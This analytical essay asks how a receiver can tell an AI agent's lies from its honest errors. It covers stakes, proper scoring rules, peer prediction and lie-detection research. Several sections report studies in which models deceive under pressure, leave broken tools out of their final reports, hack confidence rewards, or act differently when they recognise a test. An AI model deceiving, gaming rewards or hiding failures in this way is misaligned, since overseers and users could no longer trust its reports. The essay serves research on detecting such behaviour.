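If a sender can't prove its claim, it may still be able to do something that a liar would find too expensive. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore identify able applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful. This works only if

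cost to a good sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a bad sender.

Making a claim expensive does not by itself make it credible. Suppose that being believed about a package is worth 10 to its publisher, honest or not. A registration fee of 5 deters nobody and a fee of 15 deters everybody, so neither helps the receiver tell honest publishers from malicious ones. A promise to pay 100 if the package proves malicious does help. If malicious code is discovered one time in five, the promise costs a publisher of malware 20 on average, which is more than it gains. An honest publisher whose packages have a 1% chance of containing malware it missed pays only 0.2 on average, so it can afford to make the promise.

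Language models have probably weakened some older signals. A long, careful review used to suggest that its author had read the code, because writing one without reading it was hard work. An agent can now write an equally fluent review of code it has never opened, with almost no effort.

### How large a stake has to be

A promise to pay is worth little if the sender can disappear. A stake solves this by making the sender deposit the money in advance. If the sender keeps whatever a lie earns but loses its whole stake when caught, lying doesn't pay as long as

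chance of being caught × stake > gain from the lie.

If a lie gains 10 and is caught 20% of the time, the stake must exceed 50 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the system also takes back the gain from a liar it catches, as in the formula in *EigenAI*, a stake above 40 is enough. If it takes only half the stake and leaves the liar the gain, the stake must exceed 100.

The trouble is that the rule also punishes honest mistakes. Suppose a sender with an accuracy of 0.9 always reports what it believes, and the system catches a fifth of all false messages. With a stake of 50, the sender loses on average

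0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1

per message. If it earns less than that, it will leave. More frequent checks don't help. If the system catches 40% of false messages, it can halve the stake to 25, but the honest sender still loses 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 = 1.

A stake of 50 is too small for this sender. Because its beliefs are wrong 10% of the time, a tenth of its lies are true by accident, and a tenth of its honest messages are false. Lying therefore raises the chance of a false message by only 80 percentage points, and the stake has to exceed 10 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 62.5. For a sender with an accuracy of 0.6, the stake has to exceed 250. That sender would lose an average of at least 20 per message even when honest, twice what it would gain from a lie, so stakes suit senders that know their subject well.

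The system can pay honest senders enough to cover these losses. *TRUST* (2026), a design for paying people to audit AI systems, calculates an honest auditor's expected income as

(1 − error rate) × reward − error rate × penalty × chance of the penalty.

With an error rate of 10%, a penalty of 50 and a 20% chance of incurring it, the reward for a correct vote must exceed 1.11. But *TRUST* counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so an auditor who is the only one to notice a problem may be penalized.

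*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) works out a similar trade-off for a network that pays strangers to run AI models. The network holds back a worker's recent earnings as collateral. A worker gains nothing by rejoining under a new name, because it starts with no collateral and faces intensive audits. But audits sometimes flag honest work. If cheating saves a worker nearly its whole payment, and honest workers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income, the audit can flag honest work only about a hundredth as often as it flags cheating. Rerunning a computation might stay within that limit, but penalising every false message from a sender with an accuracy of 0.9 would exceed it about tenfold.

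### Repeated lies and disputed faults

A stake large enough to deter one lie may be too small to deter repeated lies. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services that take only part of a provider's stake each time they catch it cheating. Suppose the stake is 100, the system takes half of the remaining stake each time it catches a lie, and the other figures stay the same. The expected penalty for the first lie is 0.2 × 50 = 10, which just cancels the gain. After the system catches the sender once, the sender's stake is 50 and the expected penalty for another lie is only 0.2 × 25 = 5, but the gain is still 10.

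Shang and colleagues show that the expected penalty on the first lie must be at least

gain × (1 + δcs / (1 − δ)),

where c is the chance of being caught, s is the share of the stake taken, and δ is roughly the chance that the provider is still in business with the service in the next round. With δ at 0.95, the sender in the example needs a stake of at least 290 instead of 100. The three services they examined all passed the one-round test. But they calculate that a provider that always cheated would still earn between about 1.5% and 8% more than an honest one.

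Taking the whole stake at the first offence closes this gap, but the honest sender with an accuracy of 0.9 would lose its entire deposit once every 50 messages on average. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking providers more often after a failure, taking a larger share from those with poor records and releasing stakes gradually. In simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

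Somebody also has to decide who was at fault. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which Mao and colleagues describe, the buyer's payment goes into escrow, and an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms before the seller gets the money. This lets agents trade work that no program can check, such as a translation. But a dishonest or incompetent evaluator can release the money for bad work, so the buyer has to trust the evaluator instead of the seller.

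### Paying for honest confidence

Stakes burden honest senders partly because the system judges every message as either true or false. A sender that is 70% sure must either stay silent or risk a fine. If it can state a probability instead, the system can use a proper scoring rule, under which a sender does best on average by reporting the probability it believes.

The best-known example is the Brier score. If a sender reports a probability q, its loss is (q − 1)² if the claim proves true and q² if it proves false. For a sender whose belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of

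0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Reporting certainty has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Underclaiming also raises the expected loss, to 0.25 for a report of 0.5. In general, a sender that believes p and reports q has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when the sender reports its true belief.

The first term gives the sender some reason to investigate. A sender that starts out 50% sure and can become 90% sure by reading the code would reduce its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09. If the system charges 50 for each unit of loss, the reduction saves the sender 8, so it will read the code if doing so costs less than 8. But the rule can't correct a mistake that the sender doesn't know it is making.

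Researchers already train language models this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70% confidence and 0.40 when it states 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can exploit it because its penalties have no upper limit. A model that has an even chance of being right and reports its confidence honestly averages 0.5 for correctness minus a logarithmic loss of 0.69, a total of −0.19. It does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which scores 0. Under the Brier version, the honest attempt averages 0.25, so it beats the deliberate wrong answer. *On the effectiveness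 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that "confidence reward hacking" does occur on practical datasets.

### When the truth never comes out

Stakes and scoring rules both need someone to find out eventually whether the message was true. Peer prediction avoids this requirement by comparing senders' reports with each other. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that the method is meant for cases where there is no correct answer to consult, or where finding it is too difficult or expensive.

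Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005. It scores each report by how well it predicts what another sender will report. Suppose two agents independently inspect a package that has an even chance of being good. Each finds a good package clean 80% of the time and a bad one clean 20% of the time. An agent that finds the package clean should think there is a 68% chance that the other one did too. An agent that finds a flaw should put that chance at 32%. The system is given these figures in advance, turns each report into the corresponding forecast, and grades that forecast with the Brier score.

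If the other agent is honest, an agent that found the package clean expects to lose 0.22 by saying so and 0.35 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by departing from it alone. But if both agents say "clean" without looking, each loses only 0.10, so they do better by colluding than by doing the work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) mentions this weakness and notes that the method assumes the agents start with the same beliefs and their observations are statistically related.

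Later versions compare reports on many tasks and reward the statistical dependence between them, so an agent that always says "clean" earns nothing on average. But *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that one standard version guarantees honesty only with an infinite number of questions. In several others, an honest agent can get a negative score by bad luck, so a cautious agent might prefer to give the same answer every time.

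Peer prediction also handles expertise badly. An agent that has found a well-hidden backdoor may expect the other agent to miss it, in which case it scores better by reporting "clean" as well. If the agents are copies of one model, shared mistakes will make their reports match, and the system will reward them for that too.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

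ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / share that respondents predicted),

where the prediction is a geometric average. Suppose 30% of agents call a package malicious, but the group predicted only 10%. Those agents score ln 3, or 1.10, while the agents that called it safe score ln(0.7 / 0.9), or −0.25. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. Honesty pays because anyone who holds a view has some evidence that others hold it, and so should expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

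The system no longer needs to know the agents' starting beliefs, but the agents must still all start with the same beliefs, and the guarantee holds only for large groups. If everyone gives the same answer and correctly predicts that everyone will, everyone scores zero. If everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, they score as well as if all were honest.

### Trying these methods on language models

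Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a model not to give up its own answer when a user disagrees. They sampled 64 responses from the model for each question and treated each response as coming from a separate respondent. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions. On 100 true-or-false test questions, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure 23% of the time before training and 4% afterward. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

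Without pressure, the model's accuracy fell by two points. It had stopped abandoning correct answers but hadn't learned any new facts. Mytsyk and colleagues say the same reward would preserve a model's errors if its beliefs were wrong.

The method may not work for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups didn't reduce it significantly. Three of the other four small models showed no clear change on the true-or-false questions after training. The result shows that such a reward can be useful in training, but it is weak evidence that language models respond to the incentives as the theory assumes.

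Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored answers by peer prediction. A third model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. That other participant's score is the increase in log-probability. The expert can be far weaker than the participants. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Using a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

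Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same starting beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. The proof doesn't cover collusion. In groups of four where at least half the participants were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored higher when the expert was about as large as they were. A much smaller expert did better in the same situation. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematics topics, but −0.56 for general knowledge. The negative correlation is discouraging for messages that report facts the receiver can't work out for itself.

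In both studies, the researchers trained the models themselves. A company could do the same with its own agents, but a receiver can't retrain a stranger's agent. It can only offer the stranger money, and the stranger may gain more elsewhere.

### Senders with something else to gain

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 10% chance that its package is safe, and a sale is worth 10. Claiming to be certain that the package is safe raises the seller's expected Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.90. To deter the claim, the system has to charge more than 12.3 for each unit of loss, or about 62 if the truth is discovered only one time in five. The required stake grows with the prize, so if a lie would let the sender steal a million dollars and is caught 20% of the time, the stake has to exceed five million. As Hu and Rong point out, no stake deters a saboteur that is willing to lose the money.

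Even a modest outside gain distorts reports. Suppose a sender gains g × q from reporting a probability q, and the system charges k for each unit of Brier loss. Its best report is then

q = belief + g / (2k),

up to a maximum of 1. With g at 10 and k at 50, the sender adds 0.1 to its true belief. A receiver that knows both numbers can subtract the exaggeration, but to know g it has to know what the sender wants.

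A designer also can't set a stake without estimating what a lie would be worth to the sender, which may differ greatly between an ordinary seller, a competitor and a thief. Relying on proof and incentives therefore requires much of the information about motives that it was meant to make unnecessary, although the designer can use an upper limit on the gain instead of judging each sender's character.

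Constraint lowers that limit. If the receiver runs the package on an isolated machine with no passwords or payment details, malware can steal less. If this reduces the gain from a lie from 10 to 2, a stake of just over 10 is enough, instead of 50, and the honest sender with an accuracy of 0.9 loses only about 0.2 per message to penalties for its mistakes. The isolation also limits the harm from those mistakes, which no stake can do. But the receiver eventually has to give a payment package access to payments, which raises the gain from a lie again.

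## Can a receiver tell a lie from an error?

Estimating honesty and accuracy separately makes sense only if a receiver can learn something about each. Otherwise a two-part score is guesswork, and the receiver might as well count false messages, as the accuracy position recommends, or rely on stakes, which penalise lies and errors alike. Weighting by motive is less affected, because a receiver can know that a sender earns a commission without knowing why any of its past messages were false. But a commission shows only that the sender has a reason to lie. To find out how often it does lie, the receiver still has to separate its lies from its errors.

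### Why counting is not enough

A sender might have an accuracy of 0.9 and an honesty of 0.6, and report the opposite of what it believes whenever it is dishonest. By the formula for such a sender, it is right 58% of the time, the same as an honest sender with an accuracy of 0.58. The dishonest sender's beliefs are far more accurate, but a message from either sender has a 58% chance of being true whether the package is safe or malicious, so a receiver cannot tell them apart by counting how often each is right.

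A longer record doesn't help. Rearranging the formula gives

(2h − 1)(2a − 1) = 2r − 1.

With r at 0.58, the right-hand side is 0.16, and many pairs of h and a fit, including h = 0.7 and a = 0.7. More data improves the receiver's estimate of r but doesn't help it tell which pair produced r, which statisticians call an identification problem.

The example assumes that the sender lies at random and in both directions, as a saboteur might. A seller usually lies in favor of one answer, which leaves a pattern. It is also difficult to tell sabotage from hard bargaining.

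### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the sender, with the same accuracy and honesty, says "safe" whenever it is dishonest. It reviews 100 packages, half of them safe. On average, it is right about 74 of them. An honest sender with an accuracy of 0.74 is right equally often, but its errors fall differently:

| Sender | Errors on 50 safe packages | Errors on 50 malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, h = 0.6, lies always say "safe" | 3 | 23 |
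| a = 0.74, always honest | 13 | 13 |

About 18 of the 23 false endorsements are lies. In the other five cases, the sender believed that the package was safe.

The receiver can calculate both the sender's honesty (h) and its accuracy (a) from how often the sender says "unsafe". The sender says it for a fraction h(1 − a) of safe packages and ha of malicious ones, and these rates add up to h. Here the rates are 3/50 and 27/50, so honesty is 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.6 and accuracy is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9.

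A hundred marked messages are plenty for this. If each of an honest sender's 26 errors were equally likely to fall on either kind of package, 23 or more would fall on malicious ones only about once in 23,000 records. Twenty messages are too few, because they would contain about five errors, and an honest sender would make at least four of those five on malicious packages 19% of the time.

The calculation assumes that honest errors are symmetrical, which is doubtful for software. An honest reviewer that easily recognises ordinary code but misses well-hidden malware could make the same 3 false warnings and 23 false endorsements. The receiver may also never learn about most of the false endorsements. If it discovers only a fifth of them, it sees about five, compared with three false warnings, and the sender looks honest but somewhat careless.

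### Changing what the sender stands to gain

A weak reviewer and a lying one behave differently when their interests change. The weak reviewer misses hidden malware in anyone's package, while the liar fails to report it mainly in packages it wants the receiver to install.

The receiver can therefore begin with questions in which the sender has nothing to gain. These give an estimate of accuracy, which solves even the harder problem of the sender that reverses its beliefs. If that sender is right 90% of the time on neutral questions and 58% of the time when it has a stake, then

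h = (r + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

The honest sender with an accuracy of 0.58 scores 58% on both the neutral questions and the others. The method works only if the neutral questions are as hard as the others and the sender doesn't behave well just because it recognises a test.

A change in stakes provides similar evidence. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. One version of each task is routine, and the other adds a threat, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. The agent has all the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain a false statement such as a claim to have downloaded a file that a tool has just reported missing.

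All nine models deceived more often in the second version of every type of task. In long tasks with several rounds of reporting, the average increase was about 56 percentage points. Grok 4.5 went from 3% to nearly 100%, while Claude Opus 5 went from 58% to 83%. A receiver with only the routine results would have rated Grok as much more honest than Claude. The average increase was only about 28 points in coding tasks, where a program can check part of the work.

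Some of these inducements come close to orders. In one example, a department requires the agent to keep a claim assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may be obeying rather than scheming, so the results are stronger evidence that honesty varies with circumstances than they are evidence of what the agents want. A language model, Claude Fable 5, also judged which responses were deceptive, though it agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100.

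Receivers can also compare what a sender tells each of them. A sender that has misread the code will make the same mistake whoever asks, but a liar may tell a buyer that the package is safe and tell its own owner's other agents that it is unsafe. Language models complicate the comparison because their answers to the same question can vary by chance, and they tend to adapt their answers to please whoever is asking. The receivers should therefore each ask several times and look for differences that serve the sender's interests, though this won't catch a sender that tells everyone the same lie.

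A sender's own log is often better evidence than its statements to others. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken, and checked whether the final report disclosed the problem. When the reading tool was broken, Kimi-k2 failed to mention it 97.5% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the model that disclosed the problem most often, left it out 27.5% of the time. These models are now old, but the method still works. If the log contains an error message, the agent had the information that its report left out. The log can't show whether the omission was deliberate, and a receiver with a different owner will rarely have access to the log.

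### Measuring a model's honesty in advance

Developers and auditors can test a model under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it. MASK, the benchmark from Ren and colleagues, contains 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether its answers are consistent.

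Another language model then converts each answer into a definite position on the fact, so a program can compare the statement with the belief. If the tested model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the researchers record that separately, not as a lie.

The models tested in early 2025 had lying rates from 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). To check the method, Ren's team removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. Human labels agreed with the automated ones for 86.4% of 150 examples. This agreement is high enough to distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Grok 2, but a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

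The method assumes that the model still believes its neutral answer when it is under pressure. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that present supposed new evidence, since these might change the model's mind. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of test in the benchmark. In one of them, Ren and colleagues didn't need to question the model to establish its beliefs, because private instructions give it the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A seller's agent is in a similar position when its owner has told it what is wrong with the package.

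A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly playing to the evaluation, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a test can make a model look worse or better than it is. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, which suggests scores are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will lie.

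A benchmark score gives a receiver at most a starting estimate of h, because it describes the sender's model without the instructions its owner gives it. MASK shows how often instructions and circumstances can make a model contradict what it says elsewhere.

### Signs in the message

A receiver could try to detect a lie by examining the message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes A-Trust, a method that uses the "attention" of the model that evaluates a message. Attention determines how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text, and the model has many attention components, called heads. A-Trust records how strongly each head attends to the message. Six simple classifiers then estimate how likely the message is to be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

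In tests on groups of agents under four kinds of attack, the method caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, while two simpler methods caught at most 68%. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when nobody was attacking. In fully connected groups answering physics questions, an attack that alters messages in transit had a success rate of 94.6% without the method and 23.5% with it.

These figures measure protection against bad messages, not the ability to recognise liars. The training examples of false messages came from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against evidence, and the biased ones came from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote the examples of the other four faults. None of the labels records what a sender believed or intended. If an honest sender and a liar send the same words in the same context, the evaluating model's attention is identical, so A-Trust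 must give both the same score. When a message's factual accuracy is uncertain, the system also queries another model that can search the web, but this does not help with claims nobody can check.

The system removes an agent if it flags more than 80% of the agent's messages over the latest 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those malicious agents misbehaved persistently. The rule would not remove the sender in the earlier example, which lies in one direction and is wrong about 26 packages in 100. If the system caught 85% of that sender's false messages and wrongly flagged 8% of its true ones, it would flag about 28% of all its messages.

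### Looking inside the sender

The sender's internal state could in principle reveal a lie that its words do not. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish the activations that accompany honest statements from those that accompany lies. A reliable probe would give the receiver evidence of whether a single message is sincere, even if the sender has no track record.

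*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested such detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. In one set of tests, the researchers used prompts that led 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia they knew. In another, they used 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One, for example, assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

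The table shows median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the statement itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe of the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Suppose a detector is right 85% of the time about lies and honest statements alike. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, in favour of a lie. If the detector is right only 65% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.9, and an alarm would raise a receiver's estimate of the chance of a lie from 10% to only 17%.

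Another language model that read the trained models' hidden reasoning did better, at 82%. But the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

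If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may just be repeating a trained response. They need to know which to interpret a lie detector's score. But checking that the model still believes the sky is blue is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they already have some way to expose. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained for such experiments and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some earlier results, good and bad, may therefore be unreliable.

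Probes can also detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when comparing true and false answers from the same character. Many were tracking whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely its wording was. This is a serious weakness for judging an agent that speaks for an owner, since the agent may follow its instructions whether it is lying or telling the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data used to train it and worse than chance elsewhere. Its own method looks for knowledge instead, by comparing a model's activations on questions it can answer with those on questions nobody can answer. It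 uses the difference to detect when a model falsely denies knowing something. This is closer to what a receiver needs, because a sender that doesn't know the answer can be wrong without lying.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss true statements selected to mislead. *Telling FIBS* (2026) deliberately limits its probes to statements that the model believes are false. Such a probe would probably not flag the publisher's truthful report of three clean installs.

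*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into readable text, which could reveal more than a yes-or-no verdict. One model describes the activations in words, and a second model, trained together with the first, tries to reconstruct them from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

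Anthropic now monitors its own models partly with tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Most receivers would be in a much weaker position than Lindsey's team, which has full access to the models it studies.

### Why receivers rarely have access

A receiver usually gets only the sender's text. The sender's activations stay on the computers that run it, and its owner has good reason not to share them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of a model's activations revealed a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues to it. A seller's activations might similarly reveal the lowest price it would accept.

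A receiver that uses the same public model as the sender could run the sender's message through its own copy, but activations depend on everything the model has read, including private instructions that the receiver doesn't have. The receiver would also need examples to train a detector. Cooney's team trained a separate detector for each model, and a case study of lie detection in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used at least 5,000 labelled transcripts per model.

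If the owner offered activations, the receiver would have to verify that they came from the computation that produced the message and not from a more innocuous one. An attestation from a sealed processor could establish that, but it could not rule out that the owner had trained the sender to lie without setting off the probe. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against models trained to evade them.

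These obstacles are much smaller when both agents have the same owner, so a company can probe the subagents it runs. When the owners differ, the company hosting the sender could run the probe and send the receiver a signed verdict. The receiver would need to know the probe's error rates on that kind of message and whether the host has an interest in the sale.

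## Agents that are sincere but wrong

An agent that believes its own mistakes would pass a perfect lie detector and most other tests of honesty. It has nothing to gain from a false answer, it tells every receiver the same thing, and its log agrees with its report. If it misreads a package's code and concludes that the package is safe, it will say so with as much conviction as an agent that read the code correctly.

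A receiver that weights messages by motive will therefore give this agent's messages full weight. Weighting by accuracy works better if the agent often makes mistakes of this kind, because its record will show them. But an agent with an excellent record can still be wrong about today's package because it has just read a false web page.

Other agents often fail to catch such mistakes. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a test from digital forensics in which language models reviewed an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation depended on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 by default stops recording when a file was last opened. The models had enough knowledge to object, but most confirmed the examiner's conclusion. Anyone who counted them as independent reviewers would have become more confident in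 that conclusion without good reason.

### How one agent's error reaches the others

Becker's team ran debates between three agents without instructing any of them to deceive. Before each debate, one, two or all three agents read a short passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

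A false passage about the question lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages rarely lowered it by more than 6. The effect was similar whether the false passage read like a rumour, satire or propaganda.

Two well-informed agents can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion, so the researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but had not talked to each other. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote without discussion. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others. Debate usually helped when two or all three agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points when the group decided by voting.

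The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for a well-informed agent, so it had many more chances to convert them. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of any other dissenter. Other agents adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

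The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. These passages did far more damage than the others, so an ordinary false web page would probably do less damage.

Discussion can also lead agents to abandon right answers when none of them has read anything false. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of the same small model. On hard arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning. The team solved 20.7% of the problems, compared with 48.3% when each agent reviewed only its own work before the vote. Qwen2.5-7B agents abandoned only 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, but the team still did slightly worse than when each agent reviewed only its own work. Larger models may abandon right answers less often.

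### Stubborn agents

In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model of how opinions spread that helps to explain these results. In its simplest form, each agent updates its view in every round by the rule

new view = γ × first view + (1 − γ) × weighted average of neighbours' views.

The number γ measures how stubborn the agent is. An agent with γ = 1 never changes its mind, and an agent with γ = 0 gives its first view no special weight.

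Suppose three agents discuss whether a package is safe. One is certain that it is and has a γ of 1. The other two start out thinking there is only a 10% chance that it is safe, have a γ of 0.2, and give equal weight to each of their neighbours. Their view settles at the value b where

b = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b),

which is 0.70. Two agents that were 90% sure the package was malicious end up 70% sure it is safe, although they have learned nothing new about it. With a γ of 0 they would end up certain.

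*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this model in which agents also keep part of their current view. Agents based on six language models discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and stated a probability for each option after every round. The fitted equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the model and the type of question. Equations fitted without the last three rounds accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in those rounds. That is less impressive than it sounds, because opinions tend to settle within ten rounds, which makes late views easy to predict from slightly earlier ones.

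Each group contained one stubborn agent that argued for a wrong answer. When every agent could talk to every other, the stubborn agent turned others from the right answer to a wrong one in 33% of cases. This rose to 65% when it was at the centre of a star, with all messages passing through it, and fell to 24% when it was at the edge. A lead agent with several subagents is at the centre of a star, so its mistakes are the most likely to spread.

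Abedini's team calls the stubborn agent an attacker, but the equations don't represent intent. An honest agent with the same initial view and the same stubbornness would move the group just as far. The experiment didn't clearly separate the two either, because the researchers gave the "attacker" a random wrong answer, presented it as the agent's own belief, and told the agent to keep defending it. The results therefore apply at least as well to sincere error as to sabotage.

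Making the other agents more stubborn protects them. In the example, raising their γ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers their final view from 70% to 40%. But if the package is safe and the stubborn agent is the only one that has read the code, the same change keeps the others from learning that it is safe. Reducing the weight they give the stubborn agent is more precise. With γ still at 0.2, cutting that weight from a half to a tenth lowers their final view to 36% and leaves them as open to each other as before, but someone has to know which agent deserves less weight.

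### When agents make the same mistake

A receiver might hope to outvote a mistaken sender by asking several others. This works poorly if the others make the same mistake. The usual measure is the number of independent estimates that a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of estimates and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / ρ, which here is 2.

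The same correction applies, roughly, to likelihood ratios. Suppose five senders that are each right 80% of the time all call a package safe. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the receiver should divide the total of the logarithmic weights by 3, which leaves odds of about 10 to 1. (This is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, and only an approximation for yes-or-no answers.)

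Researchers have measured these correlations in several settings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checked labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

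| Group | Size | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Label checkers (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

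Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors coincided more between more accurate models.

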